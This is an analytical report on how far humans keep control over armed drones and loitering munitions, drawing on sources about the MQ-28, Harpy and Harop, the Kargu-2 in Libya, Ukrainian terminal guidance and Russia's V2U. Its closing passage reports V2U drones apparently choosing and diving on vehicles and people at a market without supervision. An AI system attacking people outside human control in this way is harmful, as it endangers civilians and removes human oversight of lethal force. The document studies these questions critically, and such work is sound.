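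The engineers mainly wanted to know how much directing the drones would add to the pilot's workload. The published answer is a remark by Blythe, who found it "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod". His first-hand testimony is useful, but he was a test pilot, and the team had rehearsed the sortie in a simulator with the same software and hardware. The accounts include no workload scores, reaction times or error rates. They also don't compare four drones with two or eight, so they provide no reason to treat four as a limit.

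The engineers kept the four aircraft within a few tens of kilometres of one another because a greater distance might have broken the data link. The flights therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a drone loses contact during an attack. QinetiQ said much work remained before anyone could consider such a system for operations. Shephard Media's *UK company demonstrates crewed-uncrewed teaming* describes a later trial in which a crewed jet sent orders to a real drone, a modified Banshee target aircraft, which then carried out its tasks autonomously at 350 knots.

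### The MQ-28 and Kizilelma missile shots

Two larger uncrewed aircraft destroyed flying targets with real missiles within about ten days of each other in late 2025.

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is a jet that Boeing developed in Australia to accompany crewed aircraft. On 8 December 2025, one fired an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia and destroyed a target drone. The Australian government confirmed the shot, but the fullest description of who did what comes from Boeing, which is trying to sell the aircraft. By Boeing's account, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, took custody of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. A crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorisation from the Wedgetail, and fired.

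Three aircraft therefore shared the attack. The fighter's crew supplied the target's position, the Wedgetail operator had the authority to release the weapon, and the MQ-28 had permission to manoeuvre for the shot. Firing was in consent mode, but the operator giving consent relied at least partly on another aircraft's sensor, so the quality of the decision depended partly on the data link.

Kizilelma is a jet-powered combat drone made by the Turkish company Baykar. In late November 2025, off Turkey's Black Sea coast, it shot down a jet-powered target with a Turkish radar-guided missile. According to Baykar, the drone tracked the target with its own radar while air force F-16s flew with it. In its announcement, Baykar focused on the radar and the missile and did not say who gave permission to fire or whether control passed between crews. The drone's use of its own radar does not show that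 it made the decision to fire.

In *Beyond the buzzwords*, Joyce (2025), an Australian officer, classes the MQ-28, Kizilelma and their American counterparts as "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which a human mission commander directs the team and the drones cannot yet make lethal decisions independently. That label may well suit how the MQ-28 flies, but Boeing says the aircraft waited for approval before firing, which puts the operator in the loop for that task. Joyce calls for more disciplined language about autonomy, and a separate label for each task would have helped here.

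Neither company said in its announcement what its aircraft would have done if contact had failed. If contact fails before approval, an aircraft in consent mode has no permission to fire. If it fails between approval and launch, the designers must have decided beforehand whether the permission expires. After launch, the aircraft's response makes little difference, because both missiles carry their own radar seekers and can finish the attack alone. The last human decision probably came at launch or very soon after it.

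The tests also left out the hardest judgement, which is distinguishing an enemy from an airliner or a friendly fighter. Planners had supplied a drone as the target, and everyone involved knew what it was. A successful shot is good evidence that the radar, data links and missile work together, but it doesn't much help in judging whether the operator would have caught a mistaken identification.

### The American programme

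The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, respectively. Air Force officials have said repeatedly that a person will decide on the use of lethal force. This policy could fit several quite different arrangements. A pilot might approve each shot, or approve a group of targets and let the aircraft choose when to fire.

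In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was fitting the prototypes with mission software from other companies, Collins Aerospace for one and Shield AI for the other. A common government standard, which Joyce also recommends that Australia study, lets the service change the software without redesigning the aircraft. The permission state would then depend partly on which program is loaded. An update could change what the aircraft may do without new human input while leaving its appearance the same, so a pilot who learned the old version could misjudge what the aircraft will do.

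Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses a hypothetical mission to show in more detail how such a team might fight. F-35A fighters and MQ-28 drones are attacking enemy air defences when a new threat appears. An MQ-28 recommends changing the formation and what each sensor covers. The human commander checks this against the mission's priorities, sets limits, and lets the drones make small manoeuvres by themselves, but keeps authority over the use of lethal force.

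Visser also imagines a strike in which communications break down, but the aircraft are crewed F-35As, so their pilots can still decide whether to continue. In none of Visser's three scenarios does an armed drone lose contact with the person who holds authority over its weapons, which is when the principle of human command would be hardest to uphold.

Joyce expects fully autonomous combat aircraft to be a challenge for the 2040s, partly because self-driving cars took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory to taxis in Arizona. That comparison is a weak guide to when drones might be allowed to fire automatically, because a government could allow it long before drones could tell targets apart well. Patriot launched missiles automatically in 2003, and Phalanx could fire its gun automatically even earlier.

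### Passing a drone from one crew to another

In both the British flights and the Australian shot, control of an aircraft passed from one operator to another in the air. A drone may need several such transfers. For example, a ground crew launches it, a crewed aircraft directs the mission, and a second crewed aircraft takes over if the first runs low on fuel or is shot down.

Custody can also be split between crews. NATO's standard for drone control systems distinguishes between receiving a drone's pictures, controlling its sensors or other payload, controlling its flight, and controlling its launch and landing. One crew might fly the drone while another points the camera. For an armed drone, a transfer has to specify both who is flying and who may authorise the use of a weapon.

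Confusion about which crew has control could be dangerous. If each crew believes the other has it, nobody is supervising the aircraft, and if both believe they have it, one may approve an attack that the other has just ruled out. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lost track of which station was steering even though they were all aboard one ship. On QinetiQ's airliner, the safety crew could deal with any confusion. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety crew on board, so its software should accept weapon approvals from only one station at a time and show every crew which station that is.

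A pilot might approve an attack, then hand the drone to a Wedgetail operator before it fires. If the approval still stands after the transfer, the operator becomes responsible for supervising a decision based on information they may never have seen. Cancelling the approval and requesting a new one would be safer, but it would take perhaps ten seconds and sometimes mean losing the target.

### How many aircraft one person can command

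Published figures for how many vehicles one person can control vary widely. Cummings has estimated four or five in one study and up to 12 in another, provided that automation handles routine navigation. Boeing reported in June 2025 that one operator on a Wedgetail had controlled two real MQ-28s and a simulated one. In 2023, US Air Force leaders assumed two drones for each of 500 fighters to work out how many drones to buy.

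A simple calculation from robotics, known as fan-out, helps to explain the range. Let *a* be the time a drone needs from its operator at each check, including the time to recall what it was doing, and *n* the time it can then be left alone. If the operator spends a share *f* of their time on other work, such as flying, the largest number of drones they can keep up with is

*N* = (1 − *f*)(*a* + *n*) / *a*.

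These values are invented but reasonable, and *N* is rounded down. The pilot spends 40% of the time flying, and the ground operator has no other work.

| Situation | *a* (seconds) | *n* (seconds) | Ground operator | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet transit | 30 | 120 | 5 | 3 |
| Search, with more to recall | 50 | 120 | 3 | 2 |
| Attack | 50 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The same person can manage five drones in transit but only one in an attack. Anyone who claims that one pilot can command four armed aircraft therefore needs to specify the mission phase and the tasks left to the pilot. Blythe's experience fits this table because his drones organised their own search and attack, which made *a* small and *n* large.

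Averages also obscure the delays that occur when several targets appear at once. If four drones find targets together, and the pilot needs 2 seconds to notice, 5 to judge each target and 1 to send the answer, the last approval arrives after 23 seconds. By then, a lorry moving at 15 metres per second has travelled 345 metres and may be among other traffic.

For an overloaded pilot, the natural order is to delegate navigation first, then keeping formation and avoiding collisions, then pointing sensors and deciding which drone does what. The Tornado pilot had handed over most of these tasks before the attack began. PACT's proposals for a struggling pilot are similar, with more help for flying, replanning and self-defence. But once software does all the routine work, the only large tasks left to delegate are choosing targets and approving the use of weapons.

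An overloaded pilot can hand some drones to another crew or make them wait. Handing over a drone takes some of the pilot's attention, and the new crew knows little about the situation at first, so transfers work better before an attack than during one. Waiting is simpler in consent mode, where a drone needs the pilot's approval to attack, but the drone may lose its target or be shot down while it circles.

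The greater danger is that the pilot keeps up with requests by approving all of them. Tapping a screen takes a second, and an observer can't tell whether the pilot considered the decision. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a cockpit interface for managing several uncrewed aircraft, and designers of any such interface have to decide how requests reach the pilot. They could make automatic approval less likely by showing each request, with the picture and the reasons for the identification, only after the pilot has answered the previous one. With this queue, four drones would attack little faster than one whenever each target needs its own judgement, though they could still search a wider area and carry more missiles.

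## Loitering munitions: deciding at launch or until the last seconds

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Some can stay in the air for hours, so it matters whether anyone can change the decision to attack after launch. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, which needs no human decision after launch, and the Harop, which an operator can direct almost until impact.

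### Harpy and Harop

IAI developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Crews often switch their radars off when they fear an attack, because the signal gives away their position. Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours, waiting for the radars to be switched on again.

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes Harpy's attack sequence. The crew programs each weapon at a ground control centre. After launch, the weapon flies through a series of waypoints to its patrol area, where its receiver listens for radars. When the receiver detects a suspicious signal, the software compares the signal with a library of hostile radars and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the weapon attacks. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) adds that if the radar shuts down, Harpy can abandon the attack by itself and resume circling.

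Harop also flies itself to a holding area, but it carries daylight and infrared cameras and sends video to an operator. The operator selects a target and orders the attack, and can break it off and try again with the same weapon. A satellite link lets the operator do this throughout the flight, according to FlightGlobal. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) gives the weapon an endurance of nine hours, the same as Harpy.

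| Moment | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | People set the route, patrol area and radar types | People set the route and holding area |
| Launch | **Last human decision** | People launch it |
| Transit | Flies alone | Flies alone, but the operator can redirect it |
| Search | Software compares signals with its library | The operator watches the video |
| Selection | Software selects a radar | The operator selects a target |
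| Dive | Follows the signal, and stops if it disappears | Follows the target; **last human decision** a few seconds before impact |

A Harop operator can wait for a bus to pass before attacking, or break off the dive if someone walks up to the target. The last moment to abort depends on the dive. If the dive lasts 15 seconds, an order takes 1 second to arrive, and the weapon needs 3 seconds to pull up, the operator must abort within the first 11 seconds.

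Reacting to something new takes longer. If the video arrives 1 second late, and the operator needs 2 seconds to notice a person and 5 to decide what to do, the person must appear at least 12 seconds before impact, so the operator can respond only to what happens in the first 3 seconds of the dive. An operator who has already decided to abort if anyone appears might need only 1 second instead of 5, and could respond to anything in the first 7 seconds.

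If the link fails during the dive, nobody can abort the attack. The weapon might then continue toward the target a person had chosen and strike it, as some Ukrainian drones do.

The name Harpy or Harop is not enough to tell whether the decision to attack is made at launch or in the last seconds. Bode and Watts report that Harpy gained a data link in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely, and that it is unclear whether any force has used Harpy in autonomous mode. IAI sells Harop as a weapon with a person in the loop, but DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, also lists a fully autonomous mode. Lappin reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that Mini Harpy, a smaller IAI weapon, combines a radar receiver with camera guidance. IAI offers it with a choice of human control or full autonomy, and whoever makes that choice has mode authority over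 the whole attack.

### What a commander decides at launch

When a commander launches Harpy in its autonomous mode, the decision is to destroy any enemy radar in a general area during a certain period. The weapon selects the particular radar. Bode and Watts take this description from Paul Scharre, and it leaves the commander with four matters to settle:

- **The type of target.** A library limited to one radar model that only the enemy owns will exclude most other objects. A broader one will miss fewer enemy radars but may include a neutral warship or an airport.
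- **The area.** The waypoints determine which radars the weapon can find.
- **The duration.** The weapon can search until its fuel runs low, or for less time if the commander sets a limit.
- **Who else is there.** The commander needs to know about airports, shipping, neutral forces and people living near places where a radar might stand.

The first three become settings that the weapon can follow. The fourth is only the commander's estimate, which Harpy cannot check because its receiver can recognise a radar but cannot detect a clinic next to it.

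Radar is nevertheless an unusually distinctive target. Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone researcher, told The Verge that a child in the street will not be carrying a high-powered radar. He worries more about software that identifies people from camera images, because it might mistake the child for a soldier. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, reprints the article.

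IAI advertises that crews can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. This is useful against mobile radars, but it also means a commander may not know about the radar the weapon destroys or what was beside it.

### How a launch decision ages

A commander's knowledge of the area starts to go out of date as soon as someone has checked it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the example of an archer who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting. The archer's control depends partly on how long the arrow takes to land and what could change in the meantime. A loitering munition can take hours to strike, compared with a few seconds for an arrow.

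Suppose protected objects that match the target profile, such as neutral ships with a similar radar, enter the search area at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. If *λ* is the rate and *t* is the time since the last check, the chance that at least one has entered is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*),

where *e* is about 2.718. After two hours, *λt* is 0.2 and the chance is 18%. The table also shows what happens if the commander searches only a quarter of the area, which reduces the rate to 0.025 an hour if it is proportional to area.

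| Time since last check | Whole area | Quarter of the area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 18% | 5% |
| 6 hours | 45% | 14% |
| 9 hours | 59% | 20% |

The risk here depends on the area searched multiplied by the search time, so searching a quarter of the area for six hours carries the same 14% risk as searching all of it for an hour and a half.

The calculation assumes no such objects were in the area at the last check and they arrive independently at a steady, known rate. In a war the rate is a guess, and it may jump when people flee or ships leave port together. A smaller area may also help less than the table suggests. The number of ships crossing into an area depends more on the length of its boundary than on its area, and a square with a quarter of the area has half the boundary. The rate would then fall only to 0.05 an hour, and the six-hour risk to 26%.

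Time is counted from the last check, which may be well before the search begins. If the reconnaissance is an hour old at launch and the flight to the area takes another hour, a two-hour search ends four hours after the check, when the chance is 33%.

A protected object in the area may still escape attack because the weapon may find an enemy radar first. Suppose protected objects arrive at an average rate of 0.1 an hour and transmit immediately, the enemy radar switches on at an average rate of 0.5 an hour, and the weapon attacks the first matching signal after a fresh check. One attack in six will then hit a protected object, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6.

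| Search | Hits the enemy radar | Hits a protected object |
|---|---|---|
| Whole area, 6 hours | 81% | 16% |
| Whole area, 2 hours | 58% | 12% |
| The quarter where the enemy radar is, 6 hours | 91% | 5% |
| Whole area, 10 minutes during an air raid | 63% | 1% |

Cutting the search from six hours to two prevents some mistakes, but only by reducing the number of attacks, and one in six attacks is still wrong. Better information helps more. A commander who knows which quarter the radar is in can search only there, which reduces mistakes and makes the weapon less likely to be diverted from the real target. The last row assumes that friendly aircraft are approaching, so the enemy switches on the radar an average of six times an hour. A short search at that point has a fair chance of success and leaves very little time for a mistake.

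Devitt notes that people have generally treated harm caused by a change after firing as terrible but not immoral, provided those who fired acted on the best knowledge they had. This judgment is less convincing when a munition searches a busy area for six hours, because the commander could have predicted that something would probably change.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack by a loitering munition concerns the Kargu-2, a 7 kg drone with four rotors made by the Turkish company STM. It has a range of 10 km and can fly for about half an hour. Unlike Harpy, it can attack people.

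The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, described a 2020 offensive by Libya's UN-recognised, Turkish-backed government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. In one paragraph of its 548-page report, the panel reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", as well as other loitering munitions, attacked convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were set up to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

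The paragraph does not show that a machine hunted people without human control, though news outlets soon suggested that this might have happened for the first time. Because of the word "or", the paragraph does not attribute any particular strike to a Kargu-2. Even a weapon that can attack without a data link may have had a working link and an operator using it.

The panel also did not state that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, as WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, pointed out. The Verge linked the report's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but it refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems. Press accounts dated the attack to March 2020, but the panel said only that the attacks came at some point after the offensive began on 27 March. It listed 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya, although the drones may have arrived earlier.

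Even an attack without a link would not show that the drone chose its own target. Bode and Watts describe a 2018 STM video in which the user could enter a target's coordinates and leave the Kargu-2 to carry out the attack, in which case a person would have chosen the place. The panel's word "find" suggests that the drones did more, but the report does not explain how their software worked. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that if the software merely locked on to objects and followed them, the drone would resemble a heat-seeking missile.

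The denials are not conclusive either. STM's chief executive told reporters that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Yet STM had advertised both autonomous and manual modes before the UN report, and only afterwards described strikes as entirely under the operator's control. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the drone. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. His statement is evidence of how Turkish forces are supposed to operate, but it does not establish what happened in Libya.

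Kallenborn concludes in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that outsiders know only that the drone can attack people autonomously, not whether it did. Witnesses on the ground could not have told, because the drone looks the same in either mode. Investigators would need records from the operator's control station or the drone, and UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides may not reveal everything it can do. The panel's account is reasonable evidence that one side had drones capable of attacking without a link, but weak evidence that any did so.

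STM has since begun using the word "autonomous" again. In July 2025, it announced a Kargu that can home in on radio signals, including those from the controllers of small attack drones (STM, 2025). STM's general manager called the system "fully autonomous", but in the field test he described, an operator controlled the drone's final dive. The new receiver makes the Kargu more like Harpy, which homes in on air-defence radars, but the Kargu's target is less distinctive because civilians also fly small drones.

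In a crowded place, a launch decision can become outdated even during a short flight. If someone the software would misidentify as a fighter passes every ten minutes on average, there is a 95% chance that at least one such person will appear within half an hour.

### A target or only a category?

Lawyers disagree about what a commander has decided by launching a weapon like Harpy. On one view, the commander has chosen only a type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, argues that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of attack. The user activates the weapon with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and something in the environment then triggers it.

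Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, takes the opposing view in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Like the legal scholar Mark Roorda, he thinks commanders can meet their duties before an attack, for example by using the weapon only where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep civilians away. If everything the weapon could attack there is a lawful target, the decision to launch covers every target.

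The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on people who plan attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify targets and avoid civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

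| Duty | If launch is a decision about targets | If launch is a decision about a category |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The commander establishes beforehand that whatever matches will be a lawful target | Matching the profile is not enough, because protected objects may match it too |
| Proportionality | The commander weighs the harm and advantage expected from the whole search | Someone must weigh the harm from the particular strike |
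| Precaution | The commander limits the profile, area and time before launch | The commander must also be able to cancel, or keep the search so limited that little can change |

The difference matters most for proportionality. Suppose an enemy radar is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are in open country, and at the tenth a strike would kill 20 civilians in a block of flats. Across all ten sites, the expected harm is two deaths, which a commander might consider proportionate to destroying the radar. A person who saw the radar beside the flats might well decide otherwise. Even on Nasu's view, a careful commander could avoid the problem by excluding the tenth site from the search area, but only if they knew about the flats.

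Whether launching the weapon amounts to choosing a target therefore depends less on the weapon than on what the commander knows. If intelligence has located one enemy radar in an empty desert, launching Harpy to wait for it is very close to choosing a target. If the commander knows only that some radar may appear within a large area, a use consistent with IAI's advertising, the Red Cross's description is more accurate. The first situation can turn into the second as the search continues and the commander's information becomes outdated.

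The duty to cancel an attack is harder to satisfy with a weapon that nobody can recall. If headquarters learns an hour after launch that a neutral ship has entered the area, it can redirect a Harop but not a Harpy that lacks a data link. Nasu could reply that the law requires only what is feasible. But commanders must also take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon, so a commander with both types available needs a reason to prefer Harpy. The risk of jamming may be such a reason, since an enemy can cut the link that Harop's operator relies on.

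An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes looking for human control across a weapon's whole life, including its design, testing and the training of its users. The engineers who compile Harpy's library of radars do influence what it attacks, but they make their decisions even earlier than the commander does, and they cannot know what will be near a radar on the day of the attack.

The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit others by type of target, area and duration, limits that states have been discussing at the United Nations. Nasu opposes a comprehensive ban but sees a serious problem with autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and image-recognition software may not notice that someone is unconscious or has an internal injury. He writes that using a weapon while knowing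 it cannot spare such people may amount to ordering that there be no survivors, which is illegal. Keeping civilians out of the area does not solve this problem, because a fighter who was a lawful target at launch can surrender or be badly wounded before the weapon strikes.

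## Ukrainian drones that complete an attack after losing contact

Most small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers one by radio while watching video from its camera, and can judge the target until impact if the radio link holds. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, so engineers on both sides have built drones that can finish an attack alone once a person has marked the target.

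### Why the link fails near the target

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and even a working link may lag by two or three seconds.

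Suppose an FPV drone flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 250 metres from a truck. It needs another 10 seconds to cover that distance. If the truck is moving at 15 metres per second, it travels 150 metres in that time, and a drone that flies straight on will probably miss.

One way to keep the pilot in control is to connect the drone to a long optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. But the cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) explains. Software that steers the last stretch of the flight avoids these drawbacks. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the American research group ISW, describes drones with machine vision as an adaptation to Russian jamming, but adds that they could not distinguish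 targets without human help.

### From lock-on to impact

Software that steers a weapon over the last stretch is called terminal guidance. Systems differ in detail, but an attack usually goes like this:

1. A pilot flies the drone towards the target area. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) counts three to six people in a typical strike team, including a commander who decides whether to attack.
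2. If jamming cuts the link on the way, some drones can hold their height, speed and direction until they have passed through it. The software is flying the drone but has no target.
3. The pilot finds an object in the video, confirms that it is the target and marks it, for example by flipping a switch.
4. The software locks on. It follows the object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it.
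5. While the link works, the pilot can still make small corrections. If the link fails, the drone carries on to impact.

The operator authorizes an attack on a single object by marking it as the target. If the drone then loses contact after locking on, it continues the attack without supervision, but if it loses contact before locking on, it has no target to attack.

Systems lock on at different distances. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes a Ukrainian system, TFL-1, that guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. CSIS's 2025 study describes another, ZIR, that locks on from 1 km. The table uses the example of a drone flying at 25 metres per second towards a stationary target, with a jammer that cuts the link at 250 metres.

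| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Time before the link fails | How far a pedestrian could walk before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 10 s | 0 s | 15 m |
| 450 m | 18 s | 8 s | 27 m |
| 1 km | 40 s | 30 s | 60 m |

The pilot's last decision is to lock on to the target, unless the pilot can still steer the drone away afterwards, in which case human control lasts until the link is lost. A veto took nine seconds in the earlier examples, so a pilot who locks on at 450 metres has too little time to respond to anything new. Locking on at 1 km leaves enough time, but the pilot has to identify the target from farther away, often with a poor picture.

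The enemy also influences how long the drone flies unsupervised. Against a jammer with a 250-metre range, even the latest possible lock-on leaves 10 seconds without human control, and a stronger jammer leaves more. The time also depends on the target's movement. The drone takes 45 seconds to close the last 450 metres to a truck driving away at 15 metres per second, but 11 seconds if the truck is driving towards it at the same speed.

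During that time, the lock can slip to another object. CSIS's 2026 report on Russia describes the guidance in Molniya, a cheap Russian winged drone, which looks for strong contrast and motion and does not classify what it is following. If the marked truck passes behind a bus, a tracker like this might follow the bus when the two separate. A person would then have authorised the attack without choosing the bus as its target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses a neural network to keep refining the target's outline, which should make such errors less likely.

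People can also arrive at the target after the drone loses contact. Software that follows a truck will probably keep following it when a medic climbs in, whereas a Harop operator with a working link might break off the dive.

Surrender is a harder problem because it takes only a moment. Velhan reports that TFL-1 helps drones strike people as well as equipment. A soldier can drop a rifle and raise both hands within a couple of seconds of the lock-on, and a system that only follows a shape will continue the attack. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw drones but no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until after surrendering. Someone in that position can surrender only to a drone, and if the drone has lost its link, no operator can see the surrender and accept it.

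### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figures are from a 2025 CSIS study, which reported that guidance of this kind raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS got the figures from interviews and did not run a trial. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct.

The study describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement. That is right if the success rate starts at 20%, but a rise from 10% to 70–80% would be seven- to eightfold. The improvement is smaller relative to highly skilled pilots. Operators told CSIS that success rates are 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones but 30–50% for highly skilled pilots, so a rate of 70–80% is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs.

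CSIS also says that units may need one or two guided drones to achieve what previously took eight or nine. This is consistent with the reported success rates, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. But both sets of numbers may come from the same interviews, so their agreement does little to confirm either.

The comparison is fair only if both rates are measured from the same moment. Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that crashes or loses its link before the pilot has found a target. If 40 of 100 drones reach lock-on and 30 of those hit, the success rate is 75% from lock-on but 30% from launch. The interviewees had direct experience of drones, but the companies had products to sell, and soldiers may remember successful attacks better than drones lost on the way.

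A strike can also count as a success without being precise. Operators expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it might reach a tank without hitting a weak point. More importantly for the division of authority, the figures do not show how often drones struck the right object, and a drone that followed the wrong vehicle could still count as a hit.

### The fallback in the air base attacks

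On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used 117 FPV drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian bombers. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying took the lorries to within 5 to 10 km of the bases. The roofs of the containers then opened by remote control to release the drones. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU targeted five bases and hit aircraft at four, while the munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way. hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft* reports that the SBU counted 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged.

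Pilots flew the drones remotely, with software as a fallback. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The warhead then detonated automatically on contact with "a specifically designated target". UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reveals Exclusive Footage of Massive Drone Attack on Russian Strategic Bombers* adds that the SBU had programmed the switch to software control beforehand. Losing the link therefore gave the drone permission to complete the attack without a pilot, under a rule that people had chosen before launch.

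People had settled much else by then:

- President Volodymyr Zelenskyy ordered the operation, and preparations under the SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, took more than a year and a half, according to SSU's *June 1, 2025*, a page on the service's own website.
- Operators received specific targets with little other information, RBC-Ukraine reports in an article based on Malyuk's account.
- Engineers reportedly used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, so that the drones could hit the planes' weak spots (Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes this preparation).

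The SBU's statement does not make clear how each target was chosen when a drone lost contact. The pilot may have already marked a particular bomber, in which case the fallback was ordinary terminal guidance. The drone may instead have flown to a parking place that planners had chosen from earlier pictures. Or it may have followed its route and attacked whichever aircraft its software recognised, so that people chose the type of target and the software chose the individual aircraft. The words "specifically designated" make this last possibility less likely but do not rule it out.

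Even then, the risk to civilians was lower than in most attacks. A large bomber on a military airfield is a distinctive target. At 25 metres per second, a flight of 5 to 10 km takes about three to seven minutes, which leaves far less time for conditions to change than a Harpy's nine-hour patrol. Russia responded by making the aircraft harder to recognise. ISW researcher Kateryna Stepanenko describes repainted planes with tyres placed on them in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

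### What is routine in late 2026

Terminal guidance is now common on both sides. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. By July 2026, CSIS described automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. In August, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reported growing use of drones that complete their mission after jamming cuts them off from the operator. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic homing software, according to CSIS, and Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025.

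Ukrainian long-range drones have sometimes divided the work in the opposite way. CSIS's 2025 study found that the Lyutyi, which attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, flew parts of its route autonomously, while an operator mostly steered the final approach by hand.

People still make most of Ukraine's decisions to attack. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes the country's military AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". But software increasingly finds the target before the pilot does. In a report on Ukrainian forces for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko quotes someone praising AI for detecting a target from a kilometre away and putting a square around it when "you may not even see" it.

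This changes what the pilot's consent means. In the sequence above, a person recognised the truck and the software followed it. If the software instead proposes an object the pilot cannot make out, the pilot has little basis for rejecting it, like the Patriot crews who saw only a missile symbol. Waiting until the drone is closer would help, but a jammer may have cut the link by then.

Software that steers a drone well can still be poor at finding targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to find targets that human pilots could spot. Failing to find a tank may only waste a flight, but a drone that mistakes a civilian van for a military vehicle may kill the people inside. The officer's account does not include a rate for such misidentifications.

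### V2U and the Zaporizhzhia attack

The best evidence of drones that choose their own targets comes from Russia's V2U, a small propeller-driven loitering munition with a 3 kg warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025. The Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia was using 30 to 50 a day by mid-May. Ukraine's military intelligence said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, but that a pilot could also fly it over the mobile phone network.

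Later V2U drones lacked that connection. CSIS reports that wrecks from June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. This is strong evidence that nobody could supervise the later drones or call them back, but weaker evidence that they selected their own targets, since a drone with no link might simply fly to a set of coordinates. The case that V2U selects targets depends on its onboard computer and image-recognition software, and on how the drones have behaved.

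According to Beskrestnov, in May 2025 seven V2Us over the village of Velykyi Burluk detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS interprets this as the drones deciding to leave their planned mission. But V2Us still had modems at around that time, so operators could have directed the attack. If the drones did act alone, Long War Journal suggests that their software may have been unable to distinguish military from civilian targets. Alternatively, Russian programmers may have deliberately included civilian vehicles among the targets because soldiers often use them.

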